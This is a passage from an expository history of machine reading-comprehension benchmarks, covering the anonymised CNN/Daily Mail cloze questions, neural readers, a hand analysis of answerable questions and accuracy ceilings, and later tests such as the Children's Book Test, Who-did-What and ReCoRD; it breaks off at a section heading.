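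The Attention Sum Reader also casts doubt on how much the bilinear formula contributed to the Stanford Reader's success. It used a plain dot product and still scored 6.5 points more than the Attentive Reader on CNN. Kadlec and colleagues started with random word vectors, to keep their training comparable with that of Hermann and colleagues, whereas Chen and colleagues started with vectors computed from a much larger collection of text. In *Gated-Attention Readers for Text Comprehension*, Dhingra, Liu and colleagues (2016) used the same kind of vectors as Chen and colleagues on another set of cloze questions. Their network's accuracy fell from 68.0 to 62.5 percent when they replaced these with vectors computed from the question set's own text. Some of the Stanford Reader's advantage may therefore have come from better initial vectors for ordinary words.

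Several later networks still added up the probabilities of an entity's mentions but computed those probabilities differently. *Bidirectional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (2016) reached 76.9 percent on CNN this way. The Gated-Attention Reader of Dhingra and colleagues goes through the article three times. After each of the first two passes, it multiplies the vector at each position by a version of the question vector, to filter out whatever is irrelevant to the question. It reached 77.9 percent, which was not significantly better than the next-best result. Differences of a point or two between readers mean little, because when Kadlec and colleagues trained the same network repeatedly from different random starting values, its accuracy had a standard deviation of between 0.6 and 2.5 points.

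### One vector, two kinds of information

Wang and colleagues divide neural readers into two families. Aggregation readers, such as the Attentive and Stanford Readers, combine the passage into one vector and then choose the marker that fits it best. Explicit-reference readers, such as the Attention Sum and Gated-Attention Readers, use a list of the positions where each candidate occurs and add up the attention at those positions.

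How an aggregation reader can work is harder to see, because it has to recover a particular marker from a blend of several hundred vectors, and the markers mean nothing. Wang and colleagues propose that each hidden vector comes to combine what the text says at that point with which marker it is about. They write this as Φ[c], a notation borrowed from logic, where Φ is a property and c is the thing that has it. If the bakery story reads "ent7 sold her bakery in ent3 to ent5", the vector at ent5 would combine something like "bought a bakery" with a pointer to ent5.

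A question is then a property with no pointer attached, Ψ[x]. The attention step compares Ψ with the property at each position, and the final step reads off the pointer at the positions that match. Nobody designed the networks to separate the two kinds of information, so any separation has to emerge in training. The property and the pointer only have to lie along different directions in the vector space, and need not occupy separate halves of each vector.

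This proposal has a consequence that Wang and colleagues could measure. If hₜ is the hidden vector at position t, then e(a) · hₜ should be a fixed positive number wherever a is mentioned, and zero everywhere else. They computed it for a trained Stanford Reader on the CNN test questions:

| Position t | Number of measurements | Mean of e(a) · hₜ |
|---|---|---|
| A mention of a | 164,746 | 10.70 |
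| One word before or after a mention of a | 329,366 | 2.25 |
| Anywhere that is not a mention of a | 68,451,660 | −0.58 |

The values at mentions typically vary by about 1.6 around their mean and those elsewhere by about 1.3, so the two groups hardly overlap. The value drops steeply one word away from a mention, even though an LSTM passes information from word to word.

With these figures, one can work out how the Stanford Reader chooses. The score of a candidate a is e(a) · o, and o is the weighted sum of the hidden vectors, so

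e(a) · o = Σₜ αₜ (e(a) · hₜ).

Let A be the total attention on mentions of a. The attention everywhere else is then 1 − A, and putting in the measured averages gives

e(a) · o ≈ 10.7A − 0.6(1 − A) = 11.3A − 0.6.

This rises with A, so the candidate with the most attention on its mentions gets the highest score, and the Attention Sum Reader would pick the same candidate. In the bakery example, Lindqvist would score about 4.5 and Adeyemi about 3.9, so the Stanford Reader would also wrongly pick Lindqvist. The two readers can still disagree when scores are close, because the values vary around their averages and attention on the words next to a mention also counts a little.

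The same measurements suggest that the "February" problem does not arise with markers. Wang and colleagues found that the answer vectors of different markers are nearly at right angles. On average, a marker's vector had a dot product of 169 with itself and 25.6 with another marker's vector. The average of two markers' vectors therefore has a dot product of about 97 with either of them, but only about 26 with a third. "February" can score highest because its vector lies between those of the other two months, whereas no marker's vector lies between those of two others.

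The evidence for the pointer is stronger than the evidence for the property. Wang and colleagues measured the cosine between the question vector and the other vectors. A cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It averaged −0.03 for the markers' answer vectors, which fits the idea that the question contains no pointer. It averaged 0.22 for the hidden vectors at entity mentions, as expected if questions and passages express properties in a common form. But that average includes both relevant and irrelevant mentions, and other explanations are possible.

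### Matching a statement and tracking who it is about

If this analysis is right, a reader of either family answers an anonymised question by finding statements in the article similar to the one in the question and returning the marker they are about. This takes some knowledge of language, such as how selling relates to buying in the bakery story.

The coreference software does part of the entity tracking before the network starts. Wang and colleagues conclude that all the readers they examined benefit greatly from this, and the Stanford Reader does much worse on text with the names left in. The network is left mainly with the pronouns. In the bakery story, the sentence "He had worked for her there since 2009" contains no marker, so an explicit-reference reader cannot count any attention on it. The buyer's past work there can affect the answer only if the LSTM carries that information to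 the vector at Adeyemi's marker.

The final step also combines evidence crudely. The question about the bakery has two conditions, that X bought it and that X used to work there. A reader that adds up attention has no separate step to check that one entity meets both. An entity that partly fits the question in several places can score higher than one that fits it fully in a single place, as in the article about the film.

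More recent work supports the idea that a network keeps track of the markers because they are shuffled. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small language models from scratch on patterns of arbitrary tokens. A model was given one example of the form ABA or ABB and had to complete a second by the same rule, with different tokens. In some versions every token could appear as A or as B, and in others each token always had the same role, as a fixed code would always stand for the same person.

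Li and Webb tested whether a model represented the roles separately from the tokens by replacing its internal representation of one role with that of the other and counting how often its answer changed to fit the opposite rule. The answer changed 98 percent of the time in models trained with tokens that could take either role, and almost never in models trained with all roles fixed. Both kinds of model had near-perfect accuracy on new problems of the type they had trained on, so accuracy alone would not have shown the difference. When the researchers reversed the fixed roles, models with a small vocabulary failed, but those with a larger vocabulary still did well.

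Large language models also have to connect a statement with its subject, and they seem to do it in more than one way. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave nine models texts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", then asked who loves pie. Nothing a model knows about people called Ann would help it here, so the names work much like markers. The study found that in short lists, models find the answer by its position, as earlier studies had concluded, for example by retrieving the person from the second clause. With twenty such pairs, position explained only about 20 percent of one model's behaviour for pairs in the middle of the list. The models also used the link between "pie" and the name bound to it, and a direct pointer to the answer. A simulation that combined all three methods matched the models' predictions with 95 percent agreement.

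## The 2016 hand check of one hundred CNN questions

In an August 2016 talk, Chen and colleagues listed eight new neural readers that had scored between 69.5 and 74.4 percent on CNN. Such similar scores could mean that the networks shared a weakness, or that the remaining questions were faulty. To find out, Chen and colleagues had built simple programs to see how many questions need little understanding, and had read 100 questions themselves to see how many have an answer that a person could find. They concluded on one slide of the talk, "We are almost done."

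### A classifier with eight kinds of feature

Hermann and colleagues had compared their networks with a traditional method, the parser that looks for matching sentence structures, which scored 40.2 percent on CNN. Chen and colleagues suspected that this was a poor representative of traditional methods, since it did worse than simply measuring word distances. They built a classifier of a more usual kind, which describes each candidate entity e by a list of features f(e) and learns from the training questions how much weight θ to give each one. The aim is for the right answer a to get a higher score than every other entity in the article:

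θ · f(a) > θ · f(e).

In practice they trained it with LambdaMART, a ranking method that combines many small decision trees instead of computing one weighted sum, so it can learn that one feature matters only when another is present.

The classifier answered 67.9 percent of the CNN test questions correctly. That is 4.1 points more than the Impatient Reader, the best of the 2015 networks on CNN, and 1.1 points more than the best single network by Felix Hill and colleagues. It compared less well with the 2015 networks on the Daily Mail, where it scored 68.3 percent, between the Impatient Reader's 68.0 and the Attentive Reader's 69.0.

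To find out which features mattered, Chen and colleagues removed one kind at a time and retrained the classifier. With all eight kinds, it scored 67.1 percent on the CNN validation questions.

| Feature removed | Accuracy without it | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the one or two words beside the placeholder also stand beside the entity | 60.5% | 6.6 |
| How often the entity occurs in the article | 63.7% | 3.4 |
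| How far the question's words are from the entity, on average | 65.4% | 1.7 |
| Whether the entity and the placeholder have the same grammatical link to the same word | 65.6% | 1.5 |
| Where the entity first occurs | 65.9% | 1.2 |
| Whether the entity shares a sentence with another entity or a verb from the question | 66.0% | 1.1 |
| Whether the entity occurs in the question | 67.0% | 0.1 |
| Whether the entity occurs in the article | 67.1% | 0.0 |

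The first feature, phrase matching, detects the shortcut in the Clarkson question, where "producer" comes directly before both the placeholder and ent193. The last feature cannot distinguish between candidates because they all occur in the article.

Removing an informative feature may cause only a small loss, because the other features may supply the same information. The word distance method of 2015 used only distances and correctly answered 50.5 percent of the same validation questions, yet removing distances from the classifier lowers its accuracy by only 1.7 points. The rule that picks the most frequent entity gains 6.1 points on these questions if it skips entities already named in the question, yet removing the feature that marks those entities barely lowers the classifier's accuracy.

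None of the eight features records what a word means, so the classifier treats "killed" and "deceased" as different words. Only one feature, the grammatical link, uses grammar, and without it the classifier still scores 65.6 percent, 3.8 points more than the Impatient Reader on the same questions. A program can therefore answer about two thirds of the CNN questions by matching phrases, counting mentions and measuring distances. Randomly permuting the markers does not prevent this, because all three methods use only the article and the question.

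### Six categories of question

In the second half of the study, Chen and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from the CNN validation set and sorted them into six categories. If a question fitted more than one category, they put it in whichever came first in the list.

In 13 questions, the words around the placeholder also appear around an entity in the article. One question begins "it's clear ent0 is leaning toward X", and the article has the same words with ent60 in place of X.

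The largest category, with 41 questions, is paraphrase, where exactly one sentence of the article restates the question in different words. In the paper's example, the question is "X says he understands why ent0 won't play at his tournament". The article quotes ent3 as saying on his event's website that ent0 had called him personally to tell him he would not be playing there.

Another 19 questions have no fully matching sentence, but a partial clue is enough. One is about a television film based on "ent2's book X". In the sentence that gives the answer, ent2 "professed that his ent11 is not a religious book". This identifies ent11 as the book, although the sentence has nothing to do with a film.

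Only two of the hundred questions fell into the category for answers that depend on several sentences. In one, ent6 says of X that "he's doing a his-and-her duet all by himself". The article contains the same quotation, but the singer's marker, ent17, is in the sentence before it, so a reader has to work out who "he" is.

Eight questions contain a coreference error that affects the answer or an important entity in the question. In one, a rapper cancels a show for ent280, but in the article a hip-hop star, ent246, cancels a show for ent249. The software gave the same group, the "SAEs", two markers, ent280 and ent249.

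The last 17 are ambiguous or very hard, meaning Chen and colleagues thought people could not answer them with confidence. One is "pilot error and snow were reasons stated for X plane crash". The article describes the crash of a small aircraft carrying several people, and the expected answer is the first of them, ent5.

They then checked how the classifier and their neural network, the Stanford Reader, had done on each category:

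| Category | Questions | Classifier correct | Stanford Reader correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Paraphrase | 41 | 32 | 39 |
| Partial clue | 19 | 14 | 17 |
| Several sentences | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Coreference error | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Ambiguous or very hard | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 100 | 66 | 74 |

If the first four categories count as answerable and the last two as unanswerable, the Stanford Reader solved 70 of the 75 answerable questions, or 93 percent, and the classifier solved 60, or 80 percent. Of the Stanford Reader's 26 errors, 21 were on questions Chen and colleagues considered unanswerable. They concluded that the Stanford Reader was already close to the best possible performance on clear questions that one sentence can settle, and that more sophisticated methods could gain little more on this corpus.

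The network correctly answered ten more of the answerable questions than the classifier did, seven more among the paraphrases and three more among those with partial clues. One would expect this from the design of the two programs, since the network's word vectors can connect different words with similar meanings. Recognising that two sentences describe the same event is part of understanding language, and the network did it well. But Chen and colleagues thought this made the reading programs more like systems for relation extraction, which identify how two entities are related from a single sentence, than like systems that understand a longer text.

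### One sentence or several

To explain why their parser did badly, Hermann and colleagues wrote that it does not easily scale to questions that require several sentences, and that "this was true for the majority of queries in the dataset", but they gave no count. Chen and colleagues, however, found only two such questions in 100, fewer than they had expected.

Their sorting rule makes that number a minimum. The category for partial clues comes before the one for several sentences, so a question that fits both counts as a partial clue. The question about the television film may be one of these, because a reader would need a second sentence to confirm that the film was based on ent11. The Clarkson question, from the Daily Mail, would be another, since it requires an inference across two sentences but also contains the clue "producer".

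As a description of what a competent reader needs, the 2015 statement that the majority of questions require several sentences appears to be wrong for CNN. Even if every question in the last four categories needed several sentences, the total would be 46 out of 100. The other 54 are exact matches and paraphrases, which by definition have a single matching passage or sentence. Hermann and colleagues may have meant something narrower, that their parser needed several sentences because it missed so many relations within each one.

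This matters for the claim that the corpus measures comprehension. The articles average more than 700 tokens, but most questions test whether a reader can find one sentence and match it to the question. A longer article makes that sentence harder to find, but doesn't require the reader to combine information from different parts of the text.

### Questions that anonymisation damaged

Chen and colleagues attribute most of the unanswerable questions to the preparation of the corpus. The coreference software caused some of the problems, and removing the names caused others.

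The 2015 paper's question about Kate Middleton is a case of the first kind, since the software gave her name and "The Duchess of Cambridge" different markers. Hermann and colleagues call this pair difficult to link. The names have no words in common, so linking them requires knowing who the Duchess of Cambridge was. Most readers of the original article would have known this and could have accepted either name, but they cannot use that knowledge to correct the software's mistake once the names are gone. Anonymisation is meant to keep world knowledge out of the test, but it works properly only if the software that prepares the test can draw on some world knowledge.

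But a coreference error does not always make a question impossible to answer. In the question about the rapper, the wrong marker is on the group whose show he cancelled. A person can still see that a "hip-hop star" who is "canceling an upcoming show" must be the rapper in the question, and the marker ent246 is itself correct. The classifier answered four of the eight questions in this category correctly and the Stanford Reader three, whereas random guessing among 26 entities would rarely get even one right. Chen and colleagues "basically" treat the category as not answerable, which seems too strict for the example they chose.

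The plane crash question shows that removing names can make the answer ambiguous even when the software makes no mistake that matters. The article lists the passengers as ent5, ent6 and ent7 "the ent12" ent3. This is almost certainly the 1959 crash that killed the musicians Buddy Holly, Ritchie Valens and J. P. Richardson, "the Big Bopper", judging by the light aircraft, the snow, the three passengers and the nickname beginning with "the". People often call it the Buddy Holly plane crash, so anyone who saw the names would probably fill in the blank correctly. With markers, all three passengers fit, and the only reason to prefer ent5 is that he comes first. Readers can no longer use their knowledge of what people call the event, and the article need not include it.

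The questions with a blank after "in", where both a city and its region or country may fit, are less clear-cut. Hermann and colleagues describe such ambiguity as fairly common in the data. Markers make it worse by hiding which place is the country and which the town, unless the article makes this clear. But a bomb that explodes in a city also explodes in the country around it, so both answers would still be true if the names were restored. Much of the difficulty comes from accepting only one of several true answers, as Taylor's exact-word scoring did in 1953. Taylor used the scores to compare texts, so a few unfair blanks did little harm. They matter more when a test ranks readers whose scores are close to its upper limit.

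Chen and colleagues classed 17 questions as ambiguous or very hard, but they did not separate those that anonymisation had damaged from those that would have been ambiguous anyway. The count therefore cannot be used to estimate how many questions anonymisation damaged.

### The ceiling of about 75 percent

Because 25 of the 100 sampled questions were unanswerable, Chen and colleagues expected it to be hard to train a reader with an accuracy "much above 75%", though they added that a reader can sometimes make a lucky guess. With a random sample of this size, the unanswerable share of the whole set could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 34 percent, and the answerable share from 66 to 82 percent.

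Lucky guesses raise the ceiling further. If u is the share of unanswerable questions and g is the share of those that a reader guesses correctly, a reader that makes no other mistakes has an accuracy of

1 − u(1 − g).

The Stanford Reader got 4 of the 25 unanswerable questions right, so g is 0.16. If u, the unanswerable share, is 0.25, the ceiling is 79 percent. As u rises from 0.18 to 0.34, the ceiling falls from about 85 to 71 percent. These figures treat g as exact, although it comes from only 25 questions. By the time they published, Chen and colleagues had passed 75 percent, reaching 77.6 percent on the CNN test questions by averaging the predictions of five networks. Their introduction puts the share of questions unlikely to be answered correctly at 20 percent instead of 25.

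The sample looks about as hard for the two programs as the full validation set. The classifier scored 66 percent on the sample and 67.1 percent on all the validation questions, and the Stanford Reader scored 74 percent on the sample and 73.8 percent on all of them with renumbered markers. Sorting the questions into categories takes judgement, especially when separating partial clues from very hard questions, and the paper reports no measure of how often two people would sort a question the same way. It lists all 100 questions with their categories, so other researchers can repeat the exercise.

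The check also covers only CNN. Hermann and colleagues noted that the Daily Mail's bullet points often share wording with the article, so exact matches may be more common there. The Stanford Reader scored 3.3 points higher on the Daily Mail than on CNN, but the classifier, which depends heavily on matching phrases, scored only 0.4 points higher. Without a hand check of Daily Mail questions, it's hard to say which categories account for the difference.

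### A ceiling mistaken for a human score

Hermann and colleagues never reported how well people do on the anonymised questions, and other researchers soon used the 75 percent figure instead. Kadlec and colleagues wrote that Chen and colleagues provide "human performance on this task". Onishi, Wang and colleagues (2016) introduced *Who did What*, a cloze benchmark with the names left in. They compared people's 84 percent success rate on its questions with "estimates of 75% for CNN", and the human performance row of their results table gives "0.75+" for CNN. *Relation/Entity-Centric Reading Comprehension* (2020) repeated the entry. *NewsQA* (2016), another set of questions on CNN articles, cites Chen and colleagues on how little reasoning the earlier task requires and adds that the strongest models nearly match humans on it.

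Chen and colleagues judged how many questions a person could answer, but did not report testing how many people would get right. Mistakes on answerable questions would lower a person's score, and guessing between two or three plausible entities on the others would raise it. Someone who answered 95 percent of the answerable questions correctly and guessed a third of the rest would score about 80 percent. Human accuracy could be higher or lower than 75 percent, depending on how carefully people read a page full of codes.

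Onishi and colleagues therefore compare a measured human score on their own benchmark with an estimated one on CNN. Their 84 percent comes from two people who answered a sample of 100 questions. The best machine reader in their table scored 65 percent on the new benchmark, 19 points below people, and the best on CNN scored 74 percent. People would have to score 93 percent on CNN for the two gaps to be equal, so even a fairly large error in the CNN estimate would not undermine their argument that the gap is larger on the new benchmark than on older ones. The suggestion that machines had nearly caught up with people on CNN is much less secure, because it depends on the exact human score there, which no one had measured.

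### Scores above the ceiling

Neural readers continued to improve slowly after the hand check. *Bidirectional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* had reached 76.9 percent and the Gated-Attention Reader 77.9. In *Linguistic Knowledge as Memory for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Dhingra, Yang and colleagues (2017) added direct connections between successive mentions of the same entity to the Gated-Attention Reader, so that information about an entity could skip the words in between. This required no further software, since the markers already show which names corefer. The connections raised the score to 78.6 percent. Dhingra, Yang and colleagues called the 0.7-point gain impressive because earlier work had put the upper bound close to that score.

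Larger gains came from pretrained models, which learn from a great deal of ordinary text before they train on the questions. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, trained 20 models on CNN, among them several of the best-known pretrained ones:

| Model | Pretrained | CNN accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional Attention Flow | no | 75.6% |
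| MnemonicReader | no | 79.5% |
| BERT-base | yes | 79.7% |
| BERT-large | yes | 82.5% |
| SpanBERT-large | yes | 84.8% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | yes | 86.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | yes | 86.8% |

The highest score is almost 12 points above the predicted 75 percent, even though the conditions made high scores harder to reach. To save computation, Liu and colleagues used only 100,000 of the 380,298 training questions. They also withheld the list of candidates, so the models had to pick the answer out of the whole article. Their version of Bidirectional Attention Flow scored 1.3 points lower than the original.

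One model's results show how much performance depends on the markers. Its standard software replaced every word outside a fixed vocabulary, including many of the markers, with the same symbol for "unknown". The model couldn't tell the entities apart and did no better than the baseline that always gives the most common choice. When Liu and colleagues kept the markers distinct, it scored 72.7 percent.

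If a quarter of the questions were unanswerable, RoBERTa-large would have had to answer all the others correctly and guess 47 percent of the unanswerable ones to reach its score. That is barely possible where two entities are plausible and unlikely where there are three, as in the plane crash example. If 18 percent were unanswerable, the low end of the sampling range, it would need to guess only about 27 percent of them. The later scores therefore don't contradict the sample, but they make 25 percent look too high as an estimate of the share of unanswerable questions.

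Luck also doesn't explain why the better models kept scoring higher. Liu and colleagues compared the rankings of their 20 models on CNN and on SQuAD, a benchmark of questions that people wrote about Wikipedia passages. The agreement was 0.82 on a scale where 1 means an identical order, and the improvements from one pretrained model to the next mostly appeared on both benchmarks. If every correct answer beyond 75 percent had been a guess, the order of the strongest models on CNN would have had little to do with their order on SQuAD.

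Some questions that looked ambiguous to Chen and colleagues may have followed a pattern. With 100,000 examples, a model can learn whether CNN's editors tend to put the city or the country after "in", or that the first person in a list is usually the one they name in a bullet point. A pretrained model might also recognise the Buddy Holly crash from the details that remain. Liu and colleagues did not break their results down by type of question, so their scores do not show whether the improvement came from better reading or from these other sources. Running the same models on the 100 questions that Chen and colleagues listed would at least show which categories the extra correct answers come from.

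## Cloze tests that kept the names: Children's Book Test, Who-did-What and ReCoRD

Anonymisation made some CNN questions impossible to answer, and programs could still count mentions or match phrases. Other researchers building cloze tests in the same years left the names in. To keep programs from answering without reading, they used fiction, paired two articles on the same event, or deleted the questions that simple programs could answer.

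### Children's Book Test

The Facebook group whose five-word network beat the first neural readers on CNN had also built a cloze test. *The Goldilocks Principle* (Hill, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Children's Book Test, made from 108 books on Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Each item has 21 consecutive sentences. The first 20 are the passage, and the 21st, with one word removed, is the question. The reader chooses the missing word from ten that occur somewhere in the item. Because this method needs no summaries, the 98 training books yielded 669,343 questions.

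In one item, someone warns Esther, a new teacher, that Mr. Cropper is against women teachers and will secretly back the boys who misbehave. Cropper then drives her home and is charming, and Esther feels relieved. The question is "She thought that Mr. X had exaggerated matters a little", and the answer is Baxter. A reader has to infer that Baxter gave the warning. Choosing the most frequent name would give the wrong answer, since Cropper is named four times and Baxter once. Matching the nearby words would also favour Cropper, because the passage contains "that Mr. Cropper would". But there are too few names to fill the list of ten candidates, so it includes words like "fingers" and "spite", and the "Mr." before the blank leaves only two serious choices.

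Hill and colleagues kept the names because they wanted to favour models that combine background knowledge with the passage. Keeping names is less of a risk in fiction than in news, since facts about the characters in one book rarely help with another, at least for a model that has not memorised the books.

The test has separate questions for four types of missing word. Fifteen native English speakers answered a tenth of the test questions, some seeing only the 21st sentence and others the whole item. These are the percentages of correct answers:

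| | Names | Common nouns | Verbs | Prepositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, question only | 52.0 | 64.4 | 71.6 | 67.6 |
| People, passage and question | 81.6 | 81.6 | 82.8 | 70.8 |
| LSTM language model, question only | 40.8 | 54.1 | 81.3 | 80.2 |
| LSTM language model, passage and question | 41.8 | 56.0 | 81.8 | 79.1 |
| Most frequent candidate in the passage | 33.5 | 28.1 | 28.5 | 27.5 |
| Best memory network | 66.6 | 63.0 | 69.0 | 70.3 |

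Reading the passage raised people's scores by almost 30 points for names, 17 for common nouns, 11 for verbs and 3 for prepositions. Grammar and the neighbouring words usually determine the preposition, whereas the choice of character depends on the story. Hill and colleagues describe the wider context as unimportant for verbs, though the 11-point gain suggests that people used it somewhat. The LSTM language model gained almost nothing from the passage for any type of word. It scored more than eight points higher than people on prepositions, probably because several prepositions fit and the model is better at predicting the usual one. Most later work therefore used only the questions about names and common nouns.

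People got 52 percent of the names right without the passage, when a random guess would get 10 percent. This doesn't show that they knew the characters. In the Cropper question, for example, grammar alone rules out most of the ten words.

### The "Goldilocks" window

Hill and colleagues named their paper "The Goldilocks Principle" after an experiment in which memory networks predicted names best from medium-sized pieces of text. A memory network stores the passage as pieces called memories, turns each one into a vector, and compares it with a vector for the question. The researchers tried single words, whole sentences, and short windows of text centred on each mention of a candidate. For names, accuracy was 43.1 percent with single words, 31.8 percent with sentences and 49.3 percent with windows. The best window was five words long.

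However, the best size depends on the type of word. Single words worked better than windows for verbs and prepositions, and slightly better for common nouns (56.2 against 55.4 percent). The larger gain for names and nouns came from a change in training. Hill and colleagues assumed that the evidence for an answer lies in one of the windows around the right word, and selected the one that scored highest. If a window around another candidate scored higher, the program adjusted the weights. This raised accuracy to 66.6 percent for names and 63.0 percent for common nouns.

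Very short stretches of text are therefore enough to answer two thirds of the questions about names. The network did about equally well on CNN, so leaving the names in did not make the test depend on longer stretches.

Hill and colleagues also tried anonymisation on their own test. They replaced all mentions of the ten candidates with markers, both in training and in testing, and ran the best memory network again:

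| | Names | Common nouns | Verbs | Prepositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original words | 66.6 | 63.0 | 69.0 | 70.3 |
| Markers | 58.1 | 47.3 | 47.4 | 52.2 |

Replacing words with markers lowered scores by 8.5 points for names and 21.6 for verbs. A name in a story mostly serves to distinguish one character from another, and a marker can do that as well. Replacing a verb with a marker removes its meaning, which is most of the reason for choosing it. Even the 8.5-point drop is probably not all due to knowledge about the characters, because names like "Esther" also show whether a person is a man or a woman, and markers hide which candidates are not names.

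### More data, and the trouble with predicting stories

Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2016), in *Embracing data abundance*, applied the same procedure to thousands more books to produce BookTest, a set of 14.1 million training questions. When they trained their Attention Sum Reader on it, accuracy on the Children's Book Test rose by 7.4 to 14.8 points. Six other papers had improved the network design but kept the original training data, and their gains were at most 2.1 points. Bajgar and colleagues also combined several copies of the reader and beat Hill and colleagues' human score on one type of question, which the paper's introduction gives as names and its results section as common nouns. They then ran their own human study and found that there was still room to improve.

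A system that matches people on this test may still not comprehend stories as people do. A story can continue in many ways, so the first 20 sentences often don't determine the 21st. Onishi and colleagues describe the task as story completion rather than reading comprehension, and think this may explain why people miss 18 percent of the names. *NewsQA* similarly objects that comprehension probably helps to predict the missing word but may not be enough. On CNN, by contrast, the article is supposed to support the statement in the question, although it sometimes leaves the answer unclear.

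### Who-did-What: two articles on one event

Onishi and colleagues returned to news and looked for questions that the passage supports but does not repeat. To make each question, they took the first sentence of an article in Gigaword, a large archive of newswire reports, and removed a person's name. They then used a search engine to find another article, published within two weeks of the first, that mentions the same person and covers the same events. This second article became the passage. The two to five answer choices are the people named in the passage but not in the question.

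Two reports of the same event can still share sentences, for instance when both quote the same statement. Onishi and colleagues therefore rejected a passage if any sentence in it shared more than 78 percent of its words with the question, or contained the five words to the left or right of the blank. They also removed the description along with the name, so "President Obama met yesterday with Apple Founder Steve Jobs" becomes "President Obama met yesterday with X". In the Clarkson question, this would have removed the word "producer" and the shortcut that depended on it.

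One question mentions a ceremony at which "Chilean President Eduardo Frei will pass the mandate to X". The choices are Augusto Pinochet, Ricardo Lagos and the British minister Jack Straw. The passage is about Britain's decision to let Pinochet, the former dictator, go home to Chile, and it refers in passing to "Chile's president-elect, Ricardo Lagos". A reader who knows what a president-elect is can work out from this that the answer is Lagos, but someone who remembers who followed Frei can answer without reading the passage.

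Such knowledge raised accuracy well above chance. Onishi and colleagues tried an n-gram language model that ignored the passage and chose the person most likely to fit the blank. It was right 53 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for random choice. A rule that always chose the person with the most common surname in the archive scored 43 percent. Two rules that used only the passage did better, with 61 percent for choosing the person it mentions most often and 60 percent for choosing the person it mentions first.

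### How baseline suppression works

Onishi and colleagues deleted some of the questions that these four rules could answer, aiming to reduce each rule's accuracy to that of a random choice while losing as few questions as possible. Deleting all of them would have created a new shortcut, because the most frequently mentioned person would never be the answer and a network would soon learn to avoid that person.

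They sorted the questions into groups by which of the four rules answer them correctly. Each rule either succeeds or fails, so there are sixteen possible combinations C. Let |T(C)| be the number of questions in group C and α(C) the share of them to keep, between 0 and 1. The number of questions that remain is

N = Σ α(C)|T(C)|, over all sixteen groups.

The program chooses the shares α(C) that make N as large as possible, on the condition that for each rule i

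Σ α(C)|T(C)| ≤ kN, over the groups that rule i answers correctly,

where k is the accuracy of a random choice.

Suppressing only the rule that picks the most frequent person would remove about 43 of every 100 questions. That rule answers 61 correctly, and the 39 it gets wrong can all stay. Those 39 must make up 68 percent of the questions left, so about 57 remain. Suppressing all four rules removed 49.9 percent of the questions, only a little more, because the rules often succeed on the same ones. The first person in an article is often also the most frequent, so deleting a question whose answer is that person lowers the score of both rules.

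| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First person in the passage | 60% | 32% |
| Most frequent person in the passage | 61% | 33% |
| n-gram language model | 53% | 33% |
| Commonest surname | 43% | 32% |
| Random choice | 32% | 32% |

The conditions apply to each rule separately, so a program that combines two of them might still do better than chance. The neural readers nevertheless found the questions that remained much harder than those from CNN:

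| Reader | CNN | Who-did-What | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive Reader | 63% | 53% | 10 |
| Stanford Reader | 73% | 64% | 9 |
| Attention Sum Reader | 70% | 57% | 13 |
| Gated-Attention Reader | 74% | 57% | 17 |

These differences understate the change, because a random choice is right about eight times as often on Who-did-What as on CNN. The last two readers lost the most accuracy. Both add up the attention on every mention of a candidate, which Onishi and colleagues suggest had helped them on CNN because the answers there tend to be mentioned often. But Onishi and colleagues ran the first two readers on a copy of the questions with entity markers, so the treatment of names may also have contributed.

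People scored 84 percent on Who-did-What, and Onishi and colleagues attribute most of the human errors to the software that found the names and parsed the sentences. Preparing a cloze test automatically can therefore introduce errors even when the names are kept.

### ReCoRD: the same news, with the names back

In *ReCoRD*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018) again used articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, this time to build questions that need common sense, meaning knowledge that nearly everyone has and that articles leave unstated. They downloaded 148,000 articles with DeepMind's script and collected another 22,000 themselves. About 70 percent of the validation and test questions come from the new articles, because anyone could look up the others.

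ReCoRD includes the bullet points in the passage, along with the first few paragraphs of the article, instead of using them as questions. The question is a sentence from later in the same article, with one name removed. It must not share any three-word sequence with the passage, and every entity in it must appear in the passage.

In one example, the passage reports a lawsuit alleging that Led Zeppelin took "Stairway to Heaven" from "Taurus", a single by the band Spirit. The reader must fill in X in a statement that parts of the famous song "sound almost identical to significant portions of 'X'". The answer, "Taurus", follows from the common-sense idea that a copied song will sound like the original. A rock fan could also answer without the passage, using a different kind of knowledge from the one Zhang and colleagues wanted to test.

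Zhang and colleagues started with 770,000 questions and kept about one in six after two rounds of filtering. They first divided the questions into five parts and trained a neural reader on four of them at a time, testing it on the fifth. They deleted the 68 percent that the reader answered correctly, which left 244,000. Then they paid crowd workers to answer these, and the workers got about half right. They kept about 100,000 of the correctly answered questions for training. For validation and testing, they asked a second worker and kept only the 20,000 questions that both workers answered correctly.

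In a sample of 100 ReCoRD validation questions, Zhang and colleagues judged that 75 required common sense and only 3 were paraphrases. The corresponding hand check of CNN had found 41 paraphrases. In one of the common-sense questions, the passage says that Jamie Lee Sharp stole the keys to a Porsche, and the question says that X "was jailed for four years". To answer it, a reader has to know that people who steal cars may go to prison.

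Replacing the names with markers would not have prevented that inference. If ent5 stole the keys, ent5 probably went to jail. The common sense needed here depends on ordinary words like "stole" and "jailed", so Zhang and colleagues could perhaps have hidden the names and still tested it.

Zhang and colleagues calculated the human score from a third set of workers' answers. They graded answers with F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. People scored 91.7, and the best program, which used word vectors from a pretrained language model, scored 46.7. The Attention Sum Reader scored 30.4, and random guessing scored 19.1.

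This 45-point gap is partly due to the filters. The test set kept only questions that two people had answered correctly and a neural reader had missed, which raised the human score and lowered the programs' scores. Before the second filter, people had answered only about half the questions correctly. The gap shows that people can answer many news questions that the programs of 2018 could not, but it does not show what share of all news questions these are.

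### How later models passed the human score

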